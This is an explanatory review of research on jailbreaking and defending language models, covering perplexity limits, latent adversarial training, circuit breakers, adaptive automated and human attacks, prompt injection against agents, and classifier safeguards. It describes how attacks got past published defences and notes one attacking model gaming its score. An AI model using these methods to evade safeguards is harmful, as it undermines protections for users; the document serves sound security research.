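Jailbreak studies had no agreed limit like the norm ball. They used different measures, including fluency, length, running time and the number of queries, so their success rates were hard to compare. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tried to define a limit better suited to language. They proposed limiting how unusual the text may be, and also recorded how much computing an attack needs.

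They measured unusualness by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens from books, websites, Reddit and computer code. The probability of the second token in a pair is

P(w₂ | w₁) = count(w₁ w₂) / count(w₁)

They added one to every count so that unseen pairs didn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

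PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

An attack breaks the limit if any window in its prompt reaches 38,276. The researchers chose this value so that 99.9% of windows from normal text would pass. On a separate set of ordinary instructions, 99.9% of whole prompts passed too.

Suppose the ordinary pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100, and the very rare ones 1 in a billion. One rare pair gives the window a perplexity of 1,000, two give 10,000 and three give 100,000. An attacker can therefore include two such pairs in a window but not three.

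Pair counts are the same for every model, so the perplexity limit doesn't change with the model under attack. Any modern language model could measure perplexity more accurately, but each would give a different value. Software can look up pair counts almost instantly, and the counts also show which pairs made a prompt unusual and what kind of text those pairs came from.

Boreiko and colleagues measured the attacker's compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Running a model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token. The total includes every model the attacker uses, such as one that writes prompts or judges replies. They set no maximum and reported the total alongside the success rate.

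They ran five automated attacks on ten open models with 300 requests from HarmBench. They then redesigned each attack to search only for prompts within the limit. The strongest, PRS, puts the request into a ready-made template with a 25-token suffix, then improves the suffix through random changes.

| Attack | No limit | Original attack under the limit | Redesigned attack under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
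| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The perplexity limit stopped PRS completely at first, but hardly at all after the researchers adapted the attack. On one Llama 2 model, the adaptation lowered the typical perplexity of the attack's suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The example they print contains mostly ordinary English words but makes no sense, so text can satisfy the limit without being fluent.

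A stricter limit would stop more attacks. At a threshold that lets through only 95% of normal text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on the same model. But a chatbot with this filter would also reject more ordinary messages. Even the generous limit rejected 68.7% of the HarmBench requests when they were translated into Finnish and 29.0% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. The filter rejects harmless wording when its word pairs are rare in the mostly English data behind the filter.

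The limit is therefore useful for comparing search methods, but a fluent hand-written jailbreak will almost always pass it because its word pairs are common ones. A long role-play contains more windows than a short question, so an unusual name or phrase might occasionally break the limit, but the writer could reword it. PAIR, which also produces fluent prompts, was no less effective when the limit applied.

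A limit on computation doesn't restrict someone writing a jailbreak by hand either. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a ready-made jailbreak from the internet would count as an attack using zero FLOPs. Even counting the model's own computation, sending a 555-token prompt to a small Llama 2 model and getting a 512-token reply would take about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. The redesigned PRS attack typically used about 3,600 times as many.

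Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made prompts have limited value because developers will soon block them. Many of the old DAN prompts did stop working, some only after months online. A person can also write a new prompt, which takes time instead of computing power. Red teamers in the study by Li and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for each successful attack, and a budget in FLOPs does not count this time.

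## Small perturbations inside the model

Fluent jailbreaks easily stay within limits on suffix length, word pairs or computing power. Other defences apply the limit inside the model, where differences in wording may matter less. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then processes these lists and combines information from the whole prompt. Each layer's output numbers are its activations, also called the hidden state. A latent perturbation changes the embeddings or activations directly, without changing the text.

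### Many wordings, one internal change

Suppose the film club's chatbot receives a role-play about an old man and his grandson, and then a question in Base64. The two messages have almost no text in common. To answer either one, though, the model has to recognize that the user wants the ending and then start to reveal it. This suggests an argument for small-perturbation methods:

1. Differently worded jailbreaks change a model's internal state in similar ways.
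2. These changes fit within a norm ball around the state that the plain request produces.
3. A model that refuses everywhere in that ball will also refuse jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect the first step in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The space of possible inputs is vast, but a model's layers gradually turn an input into a more compressed and abstract form. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that the representation behind a harmful output "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it".

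Suppose a single number measures the model's tendency to refuse, and the model refuses whenever that number is above zero. The plain request scores 3, the role-play lowers this by 4, and Base64 by 3.5. Training that preserves the refusal under any change of up to 5 would stop both attacks. It would also stop an untested poem that lowers the score by 4.5, but not one that lowers it by 6.

### Training on shifted embeddings

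Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attacker add a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. The attack looks for the shifts δ* that make a particular harmful answer ŷ most probable. Training then adjusts the weights θ with those shifts in place:

min over θ of E[ −log p(y | x + δ*) + log p(ŷ | x + δ*) ] + E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

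The first term makes the refusal y more probable, and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with prompts x′ and replies y′, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The inner attack and outer training follow the min-max method for image classifiers, except that this attack targets one specific wrong answer.

Embedding attacks take much less compute than text attacks because the program can follow the gradient without having to end up with real words. R2D2's developers, who trained the model against GCG suffixes, needed 2,570 passes through the network to compute one attack, while Xhonneux and colleagues needed 20.

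The budget ε has a different meaning here than it does for images. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, it was 5% of the average length of an embedding. A slightly changed pixel is still a pixel, but a shifted embedding usually corresponds to no token, so nobody could read the attacked prompt. The question of whether a person would notice the change therefore doesn't apply.

The ball may not contain any other wording of the request either. If two words have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, the embeddings are about 1.41 average lengths apart, or 28 times the budget, so replacing even one word would take the prompt outside the ball. Adding a suffix also takes the prompt outside, because the attack can shift existing tokens but can't add new ones. Any protection against real jailbreaks must therefore come from the model generalizing beyond the ball, which is what Xhonneux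 and colleagues set out to test.

### Training on shifted activations

Latent adversarial training applies the shift further inside the network. Let f be the layers before the shift and g the layers after it. Casper and colleagues solve

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

An ordinary attack adds δ to the input, giving g(f(x + δ)). Adding δ outside f, as in g(f(x) + δ), changes the model's internal representation of the input instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes this as attractive because a perturbation may trigger a failure that has no example in the training data.

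Casper and colleagues first compared the two versions on photographs, using 18 types of attack that were not used to train either version. Latent training gave better trade-offs between accuracy on clean and attacked photographs. Training on small pixel changes made most networks more vulnerable to the new attacks. In a second test, a text classifier had to spot descriptions of injuries in passages that people had written to fool it. Latent training beat embedding training by only 1.1% on the researchers' measure. This test is the closest of theirs to hand-written jailbreaks, although it involved a classifier and not a chatbot.

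Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted the method to jailbreaks by having the attack aim for a specific harmful answer. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing just one, and settled on four layers spaced evenly through the network. Each layer had its own perturbation limit ε, which they chose by trying different values.

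A larger change to a text, such as changing more words, doesn't necessarily shift the model's hidden state further. Casper and colleagues say that no real input can produce some of the hidden states the attack uses. They see this as an advantage because it lets training cover failures that are hard to find by searching through text.

### Rerouting without a budget

The method that Zou and colleagues call "representation rerouting", or a "circuit breaker", has no simulated attacker and no ε. It uses one set of harmful texts and another of texts that the model should handle as before. If h is the original model's hidden state and h′ is the state after training, the loss is

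c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖₂ on other text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a harmful text originally produced the state (3, 4), training might move it to (4, −3), where the cosine and the first term are both zero. That is a shift of about 7.1 in a vector of length 5, so the first term doesn't limit the size of the change. The second term uses a norm, but only to discourage changes in how the model handles other text. The weight c₁ falls by half during training while c₂ rises from zero.

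When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its internal state shifts to one that doesn't help it continue, and the answer tends to break down. For models that already refused most harmful requests, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, so the training didn't depend on how an attacker might word a prompt. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training.

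### Results by type of attack

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after training. The studies used different requests, judges and versions of Mistral, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared with each other.

| Defence and model | Hand-written jailbreaks | PAIR | GCG suffixes | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding training, Mistral 7B | not tested | 90 → 77.5 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 0 → 0 |
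| Embedding training, Phi-3-mini | not tested | 40 → 40 | 25 → 5 | 2.5 → 35 |
| Latent training, Llama 3 8B | not tested | 8.9 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 0.9 | 0 → 0.2 |
| Rerouting, Mistral 7B | 77.4 → 6.8 | 69.5 → 23.3 | 88.7 → 11.2 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
| Rerouting, Llama 3 8B | 8.3 → 0 | 18.7 → 7.5 | 44.5 → 2.5 | 2.2 → 6.2 |

All three methods worked well against suffixes, but embedding training did little or nothing against PAIR's fluent prompts in these two cases. Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 requests, so the fall from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral is a difference of five requests. A variant of their method that penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour did better, cutting PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini from 40% to zero.

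Another attack resembles a many-shot jailbreak, with 64 examples of an agreeable assistant. Its success rate fell from 100% to zero on Mistral and from 85% to zero on Phi-3-mini. This is some of the best evidence for the argument, because the attack is readable and much longer than the requests used in training.

Rerouting offers more direct evidence on hand-written jailbreaks. On Mistral, it cut their success rate sharply, from 77.4% to 6.8%, without training against particular attacks. The improvement on Llama 3 is hard to interpret because the model could evidently already resist these prompts. Before the defence, they succeeded 8.3% of the time, while the same requests with no jailbreak succeeded 12.4% of the time.

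The measured rate of mistaken refusals depends on which harmless requests researchers use. Xhonneux and colleagues phrased theirs as commands, like the harmful requests used in training, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the researchers saw the same pattern in their own models. These models have partly learned to refuse a sentence form. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes that training on internal states teaches the model about meaning.

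### Later attacks on the defences

A month after the rerouting study appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested the study's models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, using a stronger embedding attack with no size limit. The original study had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3, while Schwinn and Geisler's attack succeeded 100% of the time on both.

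Someone who can only send text to a chatbot can't carry out this attack, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for closed models. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that unlimited attacks also broke every model they had trained. Schwinn and Geisler's result still shows that harmful answers remained available inside the rerouted models, which Zou and colleagues had hoped to prevent.

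Human testers are a more relevant challenge. Sheshadri and colleagues found their own latent-trained Llama 3 relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but succeeded with readable prompts. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that outside testers were also finding hand-written jailbreaks for the rerouted models. In the study by Li and colleagues, red teamers defeated rerouting on about half of the requests and latent training on three-quarters. Ready-made jailbreaks had scored 0% against rerouting on Llama 3, so that result predicted very poorly how well people would do with new prompts. However, Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and most of the successful human attacks took several turns.

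### Do the gains transfer to new wordings?

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer an explanation for these failures. Adversarial training tries to keep the worst-case loss low near each training prompt. It can fail because the search misses the worst perturbation, or because the training prompts don't represent the language people use. Most earlier research worked on the first problem. A better search around "How do I bake bread?" won't help if the past-tense version lies outside the region it searches.

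To test this, the researchers used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it harmful answers and had it write prompts that might have led to them. They then trained one version of Llama 3 8B on these prompts alone and another on the prompts plus embedding attacks. The table compares both versions with earlier defences on 100 harmful requests, with all figures in percentages. The last row gives the share of questions answered in XSTest, a test for excessive refusals.

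| Attack or test | No defence | Embedding training | Latent training | Rerouting | New prompts only | New prompts and embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Many random edits | 99 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 88 | 0 |
| Prompts from the diffusion model | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 23 | 32 |
| XSTest questions answered | 66.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 46.4 |

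Embedding training stopped the random edits completely but barely reduced the success of the diffusion model's prompts. Training on new prompts alone had nearly the opposite effect. Bounded internal changes therefore could not stand in for changes of wording, or embedding training would have protected the model against both attacks. The model also needed training on varied prompts.

The last row also shows a larger side effect than the earlier studies suggested. Latent training barely affected responses to the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues used, but here the share of XSTest questions answered fell by more than 20 percentage points. Rerouting appears to have no such side effect, but its developers had included XSTest in the training data.

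The combined method's success against the diffusion prompts may not carry over to other attacks, because the same technique produced both the training and test prompts. Hu and colleagues didn't test hand-written jailbreaks. They cite earlier work for the past-tense and translation failures but didn't measure these failures on their own models.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether jailbreaks have a common internal effect. Some defences simulate an attack by removing a single "refusal direction", calculated as the average difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that this mostly produces plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code and answers in other languages. A norm ball, the set of all shifts up to a fixed size, includes every direction, but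 training uses only the shifts that the search finds.

Chen and colleagues search for several shifts at once. They measure the average effect cₖ of each shift on a deeper layer and maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix [c₁, …, c_K], which is highest when the effects are large and different from each other. Two effects of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles, but only 1.41 if they are identical. They report that this method produced more varied harmful answers and made the trained models more robust to jailbreaks. It therefore seems too simple to assume one shared direction, although variety in a model's answers is only indirect evidence about how different prompts change its internal state.

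### A threat model or a training method?

The perturbations do contribute to robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the preference-based version of their training without them, the training hardly changed resistance to GCG. Across versions of one small model, the loss under embedding attacks also correlated closely with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99). Small internal changes therefore seem to be a useful substitute for real attacks that use optimized suffixes.

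Perturbing the hidden state still doesn't describe an attacker well. Casper and colleagues state that they aren't concerned with someone who has access to the hidden state, and that resistance to latent perturbations isn't their final goal. Internal perturbations are also tied to a particular model, while anyone can paste the same role-play into several chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) similarly reports that attacks on the input data transfer between models, while attacks on representations don't.

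Parts of the older threat model still apply, including a clean input (the harmful request) and a loss to optimize. But imperceptibility no longer has any meaning, and ε, the limit on perturbation size, is now a training setting. Hu and colleagues set it to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps, to have one fewer setting to adjust. Rerouting achieved similar results against GCG and PAIR without simulating an attack. The successes are therefore good evidence that the training algorithm works, but they only weakly support the threat model it came from.

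Stronger evidence would require measuring the internal changes that hand-written jailbreaks cause. Researchers could record a model's hidden state for a plain request and for many jailbreak versions of it, then check whether training protects against the versions within ε of the plain request and fails on those outside. If so, the ball would describe a real limit on semantic attacks. The test would be difficult because prompts differ in length, so it isn't obvious which tokens to compare. Training also changes the layers that produce the hidden state, so a jailbreak that was inside the ball before training might be outside it afterwards.

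## Human attackers, automated search and the lesson of adaptive testing

People found ways past the rerouting and latent training defenses that automated attacks had mostly missed. In image research, by contrast, short programs found better attacks than any person could. Semantic jailbreaks may need a human writer, or people may have written the early ones only because software couldn't yet search for readable text. Which explanation is right affects how developers test their models, because they can run a program against every new version but can't easily hire hundreds of people each time.

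*The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that images were the unusual case. In computer security generally, people find most of the best attacks, often with the help of software. Programs do well on their own only when an attack amounts to a simple search, such as guessing passwords.

### Why gradient search struggled with text

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains what made images different. Attacks such as PGD use the same kind of gradient as training. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he says. No such method finds the bugs in an ordinary program, so people have to look for them one at a time.

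Text is harder to attack this way because it comes in separate tokens, which can't change by small amounts. Attack software can only estimate what would happen if it replaced a token with embedding e by another with embedding e′:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e′ − e)

The estimate is reliable when e′ is very close to e, but the embeddings of two different words can be far apart. GCG therefore has to run the model on its candidates to check them, which took 256,000 runs per suffix at the original settings. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of text search as extremely inefficient and close to random. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps to attack a picture during training.

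Another problem is that there is no formula for harm. Carlini points out that even a function that equalled 1 for every harmful answer and 0 otherwise would be a poor guide for a search, because nearly all early attempts would score 0, including those that came closest. The usual substitute, the probability that the answer has an agreeable opening, changes smoothly. But if a search fails to produce that opening, a different prompt might still get an answer.

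Rando and colleagues add that many successful jailbreaks depend on things that are difficult to optimize, such as a persona or the course of a conversation. Gradients can be used to find a replacement for a word such as "grandson", but not to come up with a different story.

### Searching with a language model

When a chatbot refuses a request, an attacking language model can suggest a different story. Suppose the film club's chatbot won't say how a film ends but will discuss its themes. The attacking model could read the refusal and ask instead what the last scene implies about forgiveness. This search doesn't need a gradient, because the attacking model can use the chatbot's written reply to revise its request.

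*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a general attack loop with four steps: propose, score, select and update. The loop covers gradient search, human red teaming and attacks like PAIR, which worked roughly this way in 2023.

| Step | Gradient search | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Gradients suggest new tokens | An attacking model writes a prompt | A language model rewrites earlier prompts | The person writes a prompt |
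| Score | A loss, such as one based on an agreeable opening | A formula chosen for each defence | Written feedback and a rating from 1 to 10 | The person looks at the result |
| Select | The best replacements | The attempts with the highest scores | The best prompts of several different kinds | The most promising attempts |
| Update | The suffix changes | The attacking model's weights change | The next rewrite starts from the selected prompts | The person revises the prompt or the approach |

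In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model had no safety training and received the part of each defence's paper that explained its method. For each request, it had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 in total, and within a session it adjusted each attempt after seeing the last result. The evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries. It kept successful prompts of different lengths and kinds so that it didn't converge on one idea too early.

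Both methods still need a score, and an attacking model can learn to raise the score without finding a real weakness. In one test, it earned a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to copy repeated text. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025, used these methods to retest 12 published defences. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model further, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

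Only two of the 12 defences, rerouting and RPO, mainly address jailbreaks. RPO uses automated search to find a protective instruction. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests against rerouting and 98% against RPO. GCG reached 96% against RPO, so gradient search on text can still work well against some defences.

In the study by Li and colleagues, human red teamers succeeded on only about half of their HarmBench requests against rerouting. This doesn't show that software had surpassed people, because the program's score included the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which the red teamers couldn't see.

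The other ten defences mainly address prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers tested most of them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a particular action that the user didn't ask for. A program can check this, so the test doesn't require a definition of harm.

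The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the models. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
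| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed template attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these seven defences on that model with this attack alone would have measured perfect protection, none of it due to the defence. The adaptive search succeeded on the undefended model 75% of the time and revealed differences between the defences.

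The researchers conclude that defences based on prompting made models no more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The search ran only once for each task and its results vary considerably between runs, so it would take repeated runs to tell whether Spotlighting helps on this model. The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that were impossible with that filter.

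PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### A competition for human attackers

The researchers also held an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Each challenge placed the participant's text among the material that an AgentDojo agent would read. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text and try again. They didn't know whether a defence was in place. Shorter attacks earned more points, which discouraged long role-plays.

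Participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search had also attempted, the results were:

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search | 69% |

The first row counts a scenario as beaten if anyone succeeded. With so many people, even weak attackers can produce a high total, just as one attacker can by trying many times. The automated search ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers expect that several runs would have improved its result considerably.

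The search and the best individual differed by only about two scenarios, and the search did better than the two other people who tried all 29. It therefore performed about as well as a committed individual, but much worse than a crowd. The comparison with individuals is less exact because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

These figures concern prompt injection, so they don't directly measure how well people write jailbreaks. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's refusal, while a planted instruction has to divert an agent from the user's task, often without asking for anything the model would normally refuse.

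Automated attacks have continued to improve. *Claudini* (2026) describes state-of-the-art attack algorithms produced by automated research, and Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report a black-box attack that also works on models it was not tuned for. These improvements have probably narrowed the gap with human attackers, but outperforming earlier software doesn't prove that the new methods match a large group of people.

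A semantic jailbreak doesn't have to be hand-written. The attacker has to understand a refusal and think of another way to ask, which only people could do before language models could. People still have an advantage in numbers and variety, so they are useful for finding attacks that a particular automated search misses.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Image researchers learned to insist on testing defences with such attacks after many that had looked strong failed against small variations of known attacks.

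Carlini uses a defence that had recently appeared at a leading computer security conference to show how easily a test can mislead. The defended classifier labelled 92% of clean CIFAR10 pictures correctly. When he ran the developers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, so the attack was clearly not finding the worst case. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

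This happened in the area of adversarial machine learning that researchers understand best. Carlini says it has more than nine thousand papers. Given the progress by 2020, he could imagine robust accuracy on CIFAR10 reaching about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off. He worries that research on language models will repeat this experience without an equally good way to detect mistakes.

Three rules from the older research apply to chatbots with little change:

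- **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Running GCG with its usual settings tests only whether the defence stops GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends choosing and adjusting the attack for each defence, and increasing the computing power if the attack fails.
- **Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.** Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. When the search attacked a Llama model protected by MELON, it succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design and code.
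- **Distrust results on fixed sets of attacks.** A developer may have used the same prompts, or very similar ones, to build the defence. The researchers found that defences with near-zero success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

These rules concern the order of events, in which the developer chooses a defence and the attacker then looks for a way around it. They do not refer to a norm, a clean input or a human observer, so they apply equally to a role-play, a cipher and a changed pixel.

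The rules give weaker assurance for text because a failed attack is harder to interpret. Carlini said he could determine within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. When an audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend, Carlini agreed that it might, since a thousand-word prompt offers far fewer possibilities than a picture with a million continuous values. But he thought it would be hard to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

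*The Attacker Moves Second* treats resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient. It advises developers to try to break their own defences by hand, publish the code and make the system easy for others to test. Companies should also tell their human testers what defences are in place.

The paper deliberately sets no limit on the attacker's computing power because its aim is to find out whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. Its results therefore don't mean the defences are useless. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, even if a determined one gets through.

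### Is the field making progress?

A position paper by Rando and colleagues is more pessimistic about the field than *The Attacker Moves Second*. It first circulated in February 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

*The Attacker Moves Second* treats jailbreaks as the old problem in a new setting, while Rando and colleagues consider them a harder problem. The two positions are compatible, and Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that testing chatbots is more like ordinary computer security than like image research, because the best attacks are often specialized and written by experts. The principles of good testing are the same, but gradient descent, which made them easy to apply to images, is much less reliable on text.

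Companies can also complicate evaluation by changing a closed model without announcing it. If an attack worked last month and fails today, an outside researcher may not know whether the company made the model more robust or just blocked that prompt. Automatic judges can distort results as well. A defence that filters replies with a system similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score, since both will miss the same harmful answers.

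Rando and colleagues also consider whether jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image classification errors. An image classifier has to output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but not for pictures of cats, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the prompt. But they argue that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless parts, which makes it difficult even to define what the model must never output.

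Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but they think worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers under some attack. An expert with enough time may still find a new jailbreak even when every familiar one fails for an ordinary user.

The field could also return to simpler problems. Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, but they accept that a demonstration on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) similarly call for simpler datasets, measurable substitutes for harm, and shared leaderboards. The rule against the word "purple" and the secret key are tasks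 of this kind, because a program can check every answer.

Schwinn and colleagues recognize that results on simplified tasks may not apply to real systems. The history of the norm ball supports this concern, since defences that worked inside it often failed outside. But the norm ball also let researchers prove that published defences were broken, and they learned from this to test adaptively. A simple language task could be useful in the same way, even if no defence developed for it ever protected a real chatbot. It would need to allow changes of meaning, because a task limited to odd suffixes would again leave out role-play and persuasion.

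Some critics think researchers should publish fewer jailbreaks. A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with another machine-learning conference, compares jailbreak research to a competition for slightly higher scores. It argues that another fictional scenario or cipher adds little, because everyone already knows that role-play and encodings can work, and that researchers should look for new kinds of vulnerability, especially in systems whose developers claim they are robust. The post thanks Carlini and Tramèr for their comments, so its agreement with Rando and colleagues is not independent support.

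The post also reports replies from colleagues. Some said that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to larger advances. Others pointed out that researchers are poor judges of the importance of their own work.

Deciding what counts as a new vulnerability can also be hard. Adversarial poetry could be one more change of style, which the post would discourage, or evidence of a weakness that earlier safety training had missed. That depends on whether poems and role-plays get past refusals for the same reason, which can't be determined from success rates alone.

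## What replaced the perturbation budget

Companies that sell chatbots can't wait for researchers to agree on simpler problems, because they have to decide before each release whether their safeguards are good enough. Governments also increasingly ask for evidence. For an image classifier, the evidence could be a single figure, its accuracy under attack at a fixed ε. Nobody has an equivalent of ε for role-plays and ciphers, so developers and government testers instead report how long experts need to find a jailbreak, how many kinds of harmful request it unlocks, how useful the answers are, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They need the last figure because a chatbot can't be jailbroken if it refuses everything.

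### Breadth and usefulness

Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which unlock answers across most of a restricted domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies contrasts them with one-off toxic replies. A universal jailbreak can help someone through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to cyberattacks, which take dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the difficulty of the attack rises exponentially with the number of turns. If each step has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who has to complete 100 steps without a failure will succeed about 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). With retries, the same attacker would need only about 111 attempts on average to complete all 100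 steps. The argument therefore depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. OpenAI reviews accounts that make repeated attempts and may ban them, which makes retrying riskier.

OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. By Nikolić and colleagues' measure, the jailbreak tax was only 0.7%. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

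Wrongful refusals can fall while safety gets slightly worse. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology requests without their external monitors. GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%, but the rate of unsafe replies to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to limit both jailbreaks and wrongful refusals with classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's input and output. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of rules for what content to allow and block. For example, the rules may allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then uses the rules to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples, from which the classifiers learn. Some of the examples are translated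 or reworded to resemble known jailbreaks.

Anthropic can change which requests its classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic did this for one of its 2026 models. Staff described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and checked that the new classifier still caught harmful requests.

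In the 2025 study's first human test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded, but the prototype protecting the model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers then tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and it lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

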